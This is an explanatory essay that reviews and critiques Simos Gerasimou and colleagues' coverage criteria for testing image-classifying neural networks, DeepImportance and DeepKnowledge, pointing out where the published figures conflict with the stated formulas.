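# Simos Gerasimou's later work on testing deep neural networks: DeepKnowledge and GenFuzzer

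## What problem do these papers address, and what did DeepImportance already offer?

Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task, such as recognising objects in photographs, from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. Engineers use them in medical diagnostics, air traffic control and self-driving cars, where a mistake can injure people. Since 2017, a branch of software engineering has developed to test them. Part of that work is about whether the images in a test set are varied enough to reveal the network's faults.

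Simos Gerasimou has worked on this question at the University of York since at least 2020. The university's *Dr Simos Gerasimou* page lists a senior lectureship from 2023 and an interest in trustworthy software for autonomous systems. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) proposed the earlier method, DeepImportance, which judges a test set by how thoroughly it exercises the parts of a network that contribute most to its decisions. Gerasimou's co-authors, Hasan Ferit Eniser, Alper Sen and Alper Cakan, did the work at Bogazici University in Istanbul.

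The later work comes from a different team. *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) presents GenFuzzer, a method for making new test images with generative AI. It appeared in September 2023 in the new ideas track of a software engineering conference in Luxembourg. The conference programme lists all three names, but York's record of the paper lists only Missaoui and Gerasimou. Sondess Missaoui works at York, and Nikolaos Matragkas works at CEA List, a French research institute. On 25 March 2024 the same three released a second method, *DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024), which they built partly from DeepImportance.

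### Why ordinary test coverage does not carry over

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labelled examples.

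Testers of ordinary software measure their progress by code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Safety standards use such measures too. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires statement coverage for the least critical components and a stricter measure for the most critical ones. But an engineer learns almost nothing from the code coverage of a neural network. The program carries out much the same multiplications and additions for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry, so a handful of images can run nearly all of its code. The network's ability to tell cats from lorries comes from its weights. Even LeNet, a small network for reading digits, has more than 60,000 weights, and nobody has a specification of what they ought to do.

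Researchers have responded with test adequacy criteria based on activations. A test adequacy criterion is a rule that scores how thoroughly a test set exercises a system. An engineer can use the score to compare two test sets, to decide when to stop adding tests, or to steer a program that generates new ones. This approach rests on the assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. They also link a small dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about how reliable the criteria were, though publications rose again from 2022.

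The choice of tests matters more under distribution shift, when the data a network receives in use differs from its training data. A trained network usually does well on in-distribution (ID) data, which resembles its training data, but can do much worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differs from it systematically. Missaoui and colleagues cite industrial studies in which performance fell considerably after such a shift. In their example, a network learns to detect people from pictures of pedestrians, so people partly hidden behind a car would be OOD. High accuracy on ordinary test images does not rule out such a fall in performance. Errors can also be caused deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them.

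### The older criteria

Six earlier criteria appear in both the 2020 and 2024 experiments. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, was the first of its kind. The next four in the table come from DeepGauge, a 2018 proposal that divided each neuron's activation range more finely.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | The share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold |
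| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | The share of sections reached, after cutting each neuron's range in training into k equal parts |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | How far the tests reach activations above or below the range from training |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | The same, counting only activations above the range |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | The share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input |
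| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC) | The share of equal-sized "surprise" bands reached, where surprise is how unlikely an input's activations are, given those from training |

Several of these criteria depend on a number the user chooses. For KMNC, the 2020 experiments divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections and the 2024 experiments used 10, so their scores are not comparable.

Gerasimou and colleagues' more basic objection was that these criteria treat neurons alike, whatever they contribute to the answer. NC counts a neuron with a high activation even if that neuron adds confidence to a wrong class.

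### How DeepImportance scores a test set

DeepImportance first works out which neurons matter. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from research on explaining network decisions. The procedure starts with the network's output score for an image and divides that score backwards among the neurons, one layer at a time. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron feeds every neuron of the next, the relevance R of neuron j is

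R(j) = Σₖ [ a(j) · w(j,k) / ( Σᵢ a(i) · w(i,k) + ε ) ] · R(k)

Here a(j) is the neuron's activation, w(j,k) is the weight on its connection to neuron k in the next layer, the sum over i covers all the neurons in j's layer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose neuron k has 10 units of relevance and only two neurons feed it, one contributing 3 to its input and the other 1. The first receives 7.5 units and the second 2.5. Since each layer only redistributes the relevance it received, the total stays the same all the way back to the pixels.

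DeepImportance repeats this for every training image, adds up each neuron's relevance and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals. The engineer chooses m and the layer to examine. Most of the 2020 experiments used the second-to-last layer, with m between 6 and 12.

Next comes clustering. Over the whole training set, an important neuron produces a long list of activations, and Gerasimou and colleagues argue that images with similar features will land in the same regions of that list. To find the regions they use k-means, an algorithm that divides values into k groups and keeps the squared distances between each value and its group's mean as small as possible. It needs k in advance. DeepImportance therefore tries several values for each neuron and keeps the one with the best silhouette index, a measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are. For each activation, the index takes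 A, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and B, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, and computes

(B − A) / max(A, B)

An activation with A = 1 and B = 4 scores 0.75, and an activation equally close to its own cluster and the neighbouring one scores 0. The score for a given k is the average over all activations. In the 2020 experiments, each neuron had two to four clusters.

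In the last stage, DeepImportance counts the cluster combinations that the test set covers. A cluster combination consists of one cluster for each important neuron. For each test image, DeepImportance finds the combination whose cluster centres lie closest to the image's activations and marks it as covered. Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC) is the share of all possible combinations that the test set covers.

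If four important neurons each have two clusters, one of low activations and one of high, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. If some test images produce four low activations and the rest produce four high ones, the test set covers 2 of the 16 and scores 12.5%, however many images it contains.

Each added neuron multiplies the number of combinations. In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Because an image covers exactly one combination, 10,000 test images could cover at most 14% of 69,984, even if each covered a different one. A low IDC score can therefore reflect a large number of neurons, m, more than weak tests, and scores for different values of m are not comparable. The method also does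 not check whether any real image could produce a given combination, so 100% may be unattainable.

### The experiments of 2020

Gerasimou and colleagues tested DeepImportance on three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and windscreen-camera images from the company Udacity, each paired with the human driver's steering angle. They used three LeNet-family networks for the digits, all more than 98% accurate, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 77.68%, and Nvidia's Dave-2 for steering. Dave-2, the largest, had about 2.1 million parameters, whereas they put VGG-16, a standard image network, at over 100 million.

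The evaluation of DeepImportance first tested whether the neurons it identifies as important behave differently from randomly chosen ones. The experiment altered the most relevant pixels of each test image, up to a tenth of the total, and measured how far the activations of the important neurons moved, compared with those of the same number of random neurons. The average distance was 4.79 for the important neurons and 1.09 for the random ones on LeNet-4, and 2.83 and 1.16 on Dave-2. However, the test is partly circular, because relevance propagation chose both the pixels and the neurons. Switching off the important neurons and measuring the change in accuracy would have tested more directly whether the network's decisions depend on them.

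A second experiment concerned diversity. Gerasimou and colleagues made two altered copies of each test set, one with random noise in the 2% most relevant pixels and one with noise in an equal number of random pixels, and added each copy to the original set. A criterion sensitive to meaning should give the first enlarged set the higher score. IDC did so for all five networks and all four values of m, though by small margins. With six neurons on LeNet-4, it rose from 58.8% to 64.2% with noise in random pixels and to 65.8% with noise in relevant ones. Most of the gain came from adding noisy images of either kind, and the remaining 1.6 points are smaller than the standard deviation of 2.7 over five runs. The evidence for IDC is that the difference had the same direction in all twenty comparisons. NC and KMNC gave the first enlarged set the lower score. On LeNet-4, KMNC was 54.4% with random pixels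 altered and 50.8% with relevant ones.

The experiment closest to practice used adversarial examples, from four standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole image in one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) does so in many small ones. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) picks out a few influential pixels, while the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that works. For comparison the authors also added images with plain random noise, of which the networks still classified 97.4% correctly on average. The results for LeNet-5 were as follows, in per cent:

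| Test set | IDC (m = 6) | NC | KMNC | NBC | SNAC | TKNC | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 75.3 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 13.8 |
| + random noise | 48.1 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 10.8 |
| + FGSM | 51.6 | 75.3 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 71.3 | 89.1 | 40.4 |
| + BIM | 51.6 | 84.7 | 76.1 | 46.2 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 42.4 |
| + JSMA | 49.8 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 12.8 | 21.1 | 89.1 | 61.0 |
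| + C&W | 49.8 | 75.3 | 70.6 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 15.2 |

IDC rose more for every attack than for random noise, including C&W, which did not change NBC or SNAC. For FGSM and BIM, however, NBC and SNAC rose far more than IDC, whose largest gain was 4.6 points. Gerasimou and colleagues describe NC as insensitive to adversarial inputs, but their own figures for BIM contradict this, both here and on LeNet-4. The fall in LSC from 13.8% to 10.8% is also odd, because adding images to a test set should not reduce its coverage.

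The authors conclude from these results that IDC is effective in detecting misbehaviour, which is more than the experiment shows. A higher score means that the added images produced new cluster combinations, and correctly classified noisy images can do that too. The score does not identify the images that the network misclassifies, and none of the experiments used IDC to find an error that nobody had planted. The authors also report a positive correlation between IDC and the other criteria, based on the same test sets, but they do not calculate a coefficient.

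Finally, they compared IDC across layers. On LeNet-5 with six neurons, IDC for the original test set was 12.5% in the first convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image in small patches) and 35.8% in the second-to-last layer. The increase in coverage from adding noise to relevant pixels also grew with depth, from 3.1 to 7.6 percentage points. They take this as a reason to measure IDC near the output, where neurons respond more to whole features than to edges and simple shapes.

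### Importance on familiar data

DeepImportance analyses a network using only its training set. It totals each neuron's relevance over the training images and clusters the neuron's activations on those images. The 2020 experiments included altered images, but only as tests after the neurons had been chosen. On MNIST, a neuron that responds to the shape of a digit and one that responds to some quirk of how the digits were scanned could both have high relevance, though only the first would be useful on digits from another source.

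In their review of DeepImportance and its rivals, Missaoui and colleagues write that no existing technique had investigated how a network's ability to carry knowledge over to new data could inform test adequacy. They want to find the neurons behind that ability and give them the larger share of the testing effort. DeepKnowledge therefore selects neurons by comparing their behaviour on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. It keeps DeepImportance's clustering and its count of combinations.

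## How does DeepKnowledge choose neurons and score a test set?

DeepKnowledge is based on the hypothesis that when a trained network performs well on unfamiliar data, some of its neurons are reusing what they learned in training, without any retraining. Missaoui and colleagues call these transfer knowledge (TK) neurons and argue that the network's correct behaviour depends on them more than on the other neurons.

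To find these neurons, an engineer runs the trained network on its in-distribution (ID) training data and on an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. The engineer has to choose the OOD data, which can be artificial, such as images with added noise, or natural, such as pictures from another collection. Missaoui and colleagues advise choosing data that is new to the network but close to the training data in meaning, with the same image size and colour. In their main experiments, they paired the handwritten digits of MNIST with Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothing.

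The DeepKnowledge paper calls the run on OOD data "ZeroShot learning", which can mislead. The term usually refers to a classifier that recognises classes missing from its training data, often with the help of a description of each new class. Here it only means running the trained network on OOD data with its weights fixed, so the network learns nothing at this stage. A digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit, so it cannot answer "boot" when given a picture of a boot. DeepKnowledge ignores the network's answer and records which neurons respond to the picture.

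### Selecting the neurons

For each image, the algorithm records which neuron in the trainable layers has the highest activation, along with the activation's value. A neuron's preferred inputs are the images for which it was recorded. This follows activation maximisation, a technique from 2009 that describes a neuron by the inputs that activate it most.

The algorithm then turns each neuron's record into a probability distribution. It divides the activation for each preferred input by the sum of these activations. A neuron whose three preferred inputs produce activations of 5, 3 and 2 gets the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The algorithm does this separately for the ID data and the OOD data, which gives distributions p and q respectively.

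Next it measures how far apart p and q are, using the Hellinger distance (HD):

HD(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² )

The sum runs over the inputs j. HD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. Swapping p and q does not change it. Missaoui and colleagues interpret a low HD as a sign that the neuron transfers its knowledge well, and a high HD as a sign that it does not. They keep neurons with an HD above 0.01 and up to 0.05, limits they chose by experiment.

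With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as before and q = (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), the squared differences between the square roots are about 0.0013, 0.0019 and 0. They add up to 0.0032, so HD is about 0.04 and the neuron passes. If q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), a tenth of the distribution has shifted from one input to another, HD is about 0.08, and the neuron fails.

The algorithm also counts each neuron's preferred inputs in the two datasets. It labels a neuron "gained" if it has more in the OOD data than in the ID data, "avoided" if it has fewer, and "stable" if it has the same number in both. Missaoui and colleagues recommend keeping only gained neurons, arguing that these can specialise in the new domain. The neuron in the example has three preferred inputs in each dataset, so it would count as stable and be excluded despite its low HD.

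The neurons that pass both tests are candidates. The engineer keeps a percentage of them, between 10% and 50% in the experiments. Missaoui and colleagues call this the "top" percentage but do not state how they rank the candidates.

### Scoring the test set

From this point DeepKnowledge follows DeepImportance, with TK neurons in place of the important ones. Transfer Knowledge Coverage (TKC) is the share of their cluster combinations that the test set reaches:

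TKC = (number of combinations reached by at least one test image) / (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)

Here n is the number of TK neurons and cᵢ is the number of clusters for neuron i. For example, three TK neurons with 2, 2 and 3 clusters have 12 combinations, so a test set that reaches 4 of them scores 33%.

The OOD data affects which neurons the score uses but not the clusters, because those come from training data alone. If an unfamiliar image produces an activation far outside anything seen in training, the method still assigns that activation to the nearest cluster, so TKC can register a new combination of familiar activation levels but not a new level.

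Some published figures do not fit the formula. For ResNet18, an 18-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, Missaoui and colleagues give the numbers 86 and 104 for 14 TK neurons, and 11,994 and 1,934,664 for 73. Each pair seems to be the number of combinations reached and the total, since 86/104 is 82.69% and 11,994/1,934,664 is 0.62%, which are the TKC scores they report. They present the figures, however, as a rise in the number of combinations. They also say that each neuron has between two and five clusters, so 14 neurons would have at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, not 104. And the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set could not reach 11,994 combinations, since each image reaches only one. The experiments probably counted combinations in a way that the paper does not describe.

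### How the original method compared texts

Missaoui and colleagues say that their selection step was "loosely inspired" by *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019), a method for analysing language networks. *TX-Ray* introduced the distributions of preferred inputs, the comparison by HD, and the labels "gained" and "avoided". Its inputs were words, which is an important difference from DeepKnowledge.

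TX-Ray goes through a text word by word and records the most active neuron in one hidden layer. It averages each word's activations over all its occurrences, which gives each neuron a distribution over the vocabulary. Two texts can then be compared term by term, because a word such as "no" is the same item in an encyclopedia article and in a film review. If "no" makes up 30% of a neuron's distribution in one and 28% in the other, the difference is easy to interpret.

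Rethmeier and colleagues trained a network with 1,500 hidden neurons on Wikipedia text and ran it on film reviews without retraining, which is what they mean by "zero-shot". They found that 1,323 neurons had preferred words in both texts. One neuron with a low HD responded to "no" in both, and also to "but" in the reviews. They suggest that the neuron became sensitive to disagreement during training on Wikipedia, and that this was useful for processing opinions about films.

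They also explain that they worked with words because the 2009 research on activation maximisation had found that naively combining what activates a neuron across many images does not produce interpretable results. Words avoid this problem because they are discrete and recur. DeepKnowledge takes the method back to images, where the problem remains.

### Which image corresponds to which?

The HD formula subtracts √qⱼ from √pⱼ, so each ID input needs an OOD counterpart. But MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have no images in common, and Missaoui and colleagues do not explain how they pair the terms. They sometimes describe input features as pixels, but they formally define each image as one feature. Pixel positions could be paired because both datasets share them, but the algorithm finds the most active neuron for each image, not for each pixel.

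If an image only counts as a match for itself, no terms overlap and HD is 1 for every neuron with preferred inputs in both datasets. No neuron would pass the limit of 0.05. Missaoui and colleagues report that HD for their candidates reached only about 0.25, so they must have calculated it differently. The program may pair images by their position in the files, the first digit with the first item of clothing and so on. HD would then depend on the arbitrary order of the images, and shuffling one of the files could change which neurons the method selects.

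Another possibility is to sort each distribution and pair the largest terms, then the next largest. This would give a reproducible result, but it would only compare how evenly a neuron's activation is spread over its preferred inputs. A neuron that responds to sevens among the digits and to boots among the clothes could have an HD near 0. Missaoui and colleagues argue that inputs that activate the same neuron most strongly can be considered semantically similar. This argument assumes that the neuron responds to the same feature in both datasets, which the method needs to establish.

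Grouping the images by a shared property, such as a long vertical stroke, would come closest to the role of words in TX-Ray, but the published algorithm has no step for this. The paper does not give a pairing rule, so readers would have to look for it in the anonymised code repository that Missaoui and colleagues link to.

### Other problems with the selection

A neuron may have no preferred inputs in one of the datasets. Rethmeier and colleagues point out that HD is then ill-defined, so they compare only "shared" neurons, which have preferred inputs in both. *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024), a later application of TX-Ray, also uses HD to compare shared neurons. DeepKnowledge instead assigns an HD of 0, the best possible value. A neuron that was never the most active on the training data but was on a few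 OOD images would appear to have transferred its knowledge perfectly, and would also count as gained. Only the lower limit of 0.01 excludes it. The same limit also excludes any neuron whose distribution stayed almost the same, although by the paper's reasoning those are the best TK neurons. Checking for empty distributions directly would keep those neurons and still remove the ones with no preferred inputs in one dataset.

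Another weakness is that the gained label depends on the relative sizes of the two datasets. Each image adds one preferred input to one neuron, so the counts for all neurons add up to the number of images in the dataset. With all 60,000 MNIST training images as ID data and 800 OOD images, the average neuron would have 75 times as many preferred inputs in the ID data. Almost every neuron in use would then count as avoided, or as gained if the sizes were reversed. Comparing shares of each dataset, or using equally large samples, would solve this. Rethmeier and colleagues used equal samples of 400,000 words and punctuation marks from each text. In TX-Ray, they also defined a gained neuron differently, as one that had no preferred inputs before and has some afterwards, so it has no valid HD.

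In DeepKnowledge a gained neuron must also have a low HD, and these two requirements conflict. A gained neuron has more preferred inputs in the OOD data, so any one-to-one pairing leaves at least one OOD image unpaired. For that image p is 0, so it adds its full q to the sum in the formula. An HD of 0.05 limits the sum to 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so the unpaired images can make up at most 0.5% of the neuron's OOD distribution. If the neuron's activations are all of similar size, it needs about 200 preferred OOD images for one image's share to be that small. In their comparison of OOD datasets, Missaoui and colleagues used 800 OOD images, enough for about four such neurons. They report between 12 and 87 TK neurons. Very uneven activations could explain some of the gap, but the gap is another sign that the experiments did not follow the printed definitions exactly.

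DeepKnowledge's use of a single HD limit for every neuron in the network is also questionable. Rethmeier and colleagues found that neurons with few preferred words tended to have higher distances than those with many, and warned against comparing HD directly between neurons with different numbers of preferred inputs.

DeepKnowledge also compares raw activations across layers, whereas TX-Ray used only one layer. Many image networks use neurons that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. In such a network, multiplying all the weights and constants of one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it makes the activations in the first of those two layers ten times as high, so that layer's neurons may become the most active for nearly every image. DeepKnowledge could then select entirely different neurons from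 two networks that make identical predictions.

The selection step uses only observed activations and doesn't check whether a neuron helps the network give correct answers, although Missaoui and colleagues write that their analysis establishes a causal relationship between the neurons and the network's predictive performance. For example, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both show light shapes on a black background, so a neuron that responds to the background might behave similarly on both and be of little use for telling a 3 from an 8.

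Rethmeier and colleagues did test whether their neurons mattered, by removing them after retraining their network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the 85 neurons gained during retraining lowered the score on test reviews by 3.87%, while removing 740 avoided neurons raised it by 2.80%. This is good evidence that TX-Ray's labels are informative about a neuron's usefulness. It does not apply to TK neurons, because the network had been retrained and HD was not used to choose which neurons to remove.

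### What DeepKnowledge keeps from DeepImportance

DeepKnowledge keeps DeepImportance's clustering and its count of combinations but selects neurons differently. DeepImportance chose neurons by their contribution to the network's output. DeepKnowledge returns to using activations, which Gerasimou and colleagues had considered a poor guide to importance. This loses the link to the output but gives information about how neurons behave on unfamiliar data. The engineer also has more to decide. For Importance-Driven Coverage, the engineer chooses a layer and the number of neurons, while TKC requires an OOD dataset, a range for HD, a neuron label and a percentage of candidates to keep.

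## What do the DeepKnowledge experiments show?

Missaoui and colleagues tested DeepKnowledge on three in-distribution (ID) datasets: MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). They used three small networks of the LeNet family and the larger ResNet18. To select TK neurons, they paired MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and SVHN with EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to MNIST's digits.

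They made adversarial examples with four attacks. Two, FGSM and BIM, also appeared in the 2020 experiments. The momentum iterative method (MIM) works like BIM, but each small step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes many small steps, and moves the image back whenever it gets too far from the original.

### Retraining on images that activate TK neurons

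The first experiment was meant to show that TK neurons influence how well a network generalises. Missaoui and colleagues set aside 60% of each test set for measuring accuracy and used the other 40% as a source of new training images. From this pool they took the images that activated the TK neurons most strongly, and retrained the network for up to ten passes through the data. For comparison they retrained it on images chosen with random neurons, and on PGD adversarial examples. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

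| Network | Dataset | Before | Random neurons | TK neurons | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 97.75 | 91.69 | 98.84 | 9.74 |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 98.10 | 98.89 | 99.04 | 9.32 |
| LeNet5 | SVHN | 84.51 | 84.18 | 85.12 | 19.58 |
| Probably ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 99.88 | 10.97 |
| ResNet18 | SVHN | 95.77 | 95.56 | 95.90 | 6.69 |

The CIFAR-10 row has no network name of its own, and the paper tests both LeNet5 and ResNet18 on that dataset. The starting accuracy suggests that the row is for ResNet18. *Compound and Parallel Modes of Tropical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports about 61% on CIFAR-10 for a LeNet-based network, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports 91.70% for the 20-layer ResNet-20.

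Accuracy rose in all five rows after retraining with TK neurons, but four of the gains were about one percentage point or less. The smallest, 0.13 points, is about 20 images out of 15,600, and the paper does not report variation between runs. The gain on CIFAR-10 was much larger and would mean that 5,000 extra images had cut the error rate from 6.95% to 0.12%.

The adversarial column is not a useful baseline, because its accuracies are no better than guessing. Random guessing among ten classes scores about 10%. Even the 19.58% on SVHN could be matched by always answering "one", since about 19.6% of its test images are ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *DeepPatch* that retraining on many adversarial examples often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. But these networks lost almost all their ability to classify, which suggests wrong labels or a failed training run. Retraining on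 almost any set of correctly labelled images would have given higher accuracy.

The random control has a similar problem on LeNet1. The network lost six points after retraining on ordinary, correctly labelled digits. This loss is surprisingly large and accounts for most of TK's 7.15-point lead. On LeNet5 with MNIST, where the control worked normally, TK led by 0.15 points. Several random draws of equal size would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

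The dataset sizes are also inconsistent. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so the pool held 4,000, yet Missaoui and colleagues report retraining on 6,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They were supposed to measure accuracy on the other 6,000 test images, but six of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table are impossible with that many images. For example, LeNet1's accuracy can't be 98.84%, because 5,930 correct answers give 98.83% and 5,931 give 98.85%. All twelve accuracies are possible with 10,000 images.

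Averaging over several runs could also produce such figures, though the paper does not mention averages for this experiment. A more worrying possibility is that the authors measured accuracy on the whole test set, including the images they had just used for retraining. If LeNet1 had learned all 6,000 retraining images perfectly and kept its old error rate on the other 4,000, its accuracy would have been 99.10%, above the reported figure. The gains on MNIST could therefore come entirely from memorised images. The random control would have had some of the same advantage, so this does not explain why TK-selected images did better. On SVHN, where the pool was large enough for the reported 3,000 images, the gains were the smallest in the table.

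Even a clean version of this experiment would provide little evidence about transfer, because it measures accuracy on more images of the familiar kind. An obvious test of transfer would have measured accuracy on OOD data that the selection step had not used. The experiment would also provide little evidence about TKC as a score. Images that strongly activate every TK neuron all fall into the highest cluster of each neuron, so they share one cluster combination, and a set of thousands of them could have a TKC close to zero.

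### Choosing settings that make the score fall

The next experiment varied the Hellinger distance (HD), the neuron label and the percentage of candidates kept. With stable neurons, TKC on MNIST and SVHN stayed at 100% whether the authors kept 10% or 50% of the candidates. With gained neurons it fell as the percentage rose, and fell most steadily for an HD between 0.01 and 0.05. They also tried three bands between 0.10 and 0.25, but none between 0.05 and 0.10. The average TKC for gained neurons in the lowest band was, in per cent:

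| Network and dataset | Neurons at 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 17 | 45.27 | 1.64 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 15 | 75.00 | 37.39 | 10.08 | 6.43 | 0.43 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 35 | 70.12 | 17.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 35 | 38.69 | 11.55 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 49.59 | 41.67 | 19.82 | 10.79 | 0.13 |
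| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 82.69 | 38.76 | 25.57 | 13.12 | 0.62 |

Missaoui and colleagues prefer these settings because they think a good criterion should be hard, but not impossible, to cover. That is reasonable, since a score that is always 100% cannot distinguish between test sets. But adding neurons can lower the score simply by multiplying the number of combinations. A lower score is useful only if the uncovered combinations correspond to tests that an engineer ought to add, and the authors chose the settings without checking this.

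Other results also conflict with the published formula, besides ResNet18's totals of 104 and 1,934,664 combinations. LeNet4's 15 neurons, with at least two clusters each, would have at least 32,768 combinations. Each image covers only one, so 10,000 images could cover at most 30.5% of them, but the reported score is 75%. For LeNet5 on SVHN, 35 neurons would have over 34 billion combinations, and the 26,032 test images would cover less than 0.0001% of them, but the reported score is 70.12%. ResNet18's total of 104 also cannot be a product of cluster counts between two and five, because it is divisible by 13.

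The paper does not explain these figures. Scores from the same program may still be comparable, but readers cannot tell from the paper what a ten-point rise means.

### Adding adversarial examples

In the third experiment, the authors added adversarial examples to the original test sets and recorded how much the score on each criterion rose. They describe the added sets in one place as the same size as the original sets and in another as 30% of that size. The table gives the largest rise from any of the four attacks, in percentage points, with TKC based on 20% of the candidate neurons.

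| Network and dataset | TKC | KMNC | NBC | SNAC | NC | TKNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 2.1 | 14.4 | 38.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 13.7 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 1.3 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 43.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

TKC's best result was on LeNet4, where BIM examples raised it from 37.39% to 51.11%. But KMNC rose more than TKC in all twenty combinations of network and attack, NBC in eighteen, and SNAC in seventeen.

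The DeepKnowledge abstract reports improvements of "up to 10 percentage points" over existing criteria in detecting adversarial attacks, but does not identify the comparison. On LeNet4, TKC rose 12 to 14 points more than NC and LSC, but NC did not change and LSC rose by at most 0.2 points. TKNC was already at 100% and could not rise. None of these results shows that TKC generally outperforms existing criteria.

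Percentage points may understate TKC's increase compared with the other criteria, because each criterion counts different things and starts from a different level. Relative to its starting value, TKC on LeNet4 rose by up to 37%, slightly more than KMNC's 35%, while NBC and SNAC each more than tripled.

Some of the other entries cannot be right as described, because adding images cannot reduce coverage. On ResNet18, NC falls from 71.78% to 67.21% with BIM examples, and on SVHN, SNAC falls from 39.28% to 13.80% with MIM examples. Either some adversarial examples replaced original images, or the table contains errors.

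The experiment also lacks a control with ordinary images. Any new image may reach a new combination, so part of the rise could come simply from having a larger test set. In 2020, Gerasimou and colleagues had added images with harmless random noise for this purpose. A rough substitute comes from another experiment in the DeepKnowledge paper, which measured coverage on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each test set. The rise from the last quarter shows what 2,500 ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 images contributed, which is close to the 3,000 adversarial examples if the figure of 30% is correct. The rises in TKC, in percentage points, compare as follows:

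| Network and dataset | Neurons kept | Last quarter of ordinary images | Adversarial examples, largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 20% | 2.06 | 13.72 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 30% | 0.99 | 7.31 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 20% | 1.94 | 1.33 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.00 | 8.40 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.03 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.89 | 6.38 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.63 | 0.06 |

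On LeNet4 the adversarial examples clearly reached combinations that ordinary digits had not. On SVHN they added less than ordinary images did. On CIFAR-10, keeping 20% of the neurons and keeping 30% lead to opposite conclusions about what TKC detects. At 20% the adversarial examples had the larger effect, but at 30% they had almost none, while the ordinary images still raised the score by two points or more. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of the adversarial examples, because the authors added them last, when fewer easily reached combinations remained.

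Missaoui and colleagues conclude that DeepKnowledge helps engineers detect misbehaviour and adversarial attacks. However, as with DeepImportance, engineers cannot use the score to identify which images the network gets wrong.

### The comparison with DeepImportance

The adversarial results omit Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC), although the text names it among the criteria for comparison. DeepKnowledge therefore does not show whether TK neurons respond to adversarial examples better than DeepImportance's neurons do, the comparison readers would most want from a successor.

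IDC appears only in the experiment on test set size. For LeNet4 the scores, in per cent, were:

| Criterion | Quarter of test set | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TKC, 20% of neurons | 25.75 | 31.23 | 35.33 | 37.39 |
| IDC, 4 neurons | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
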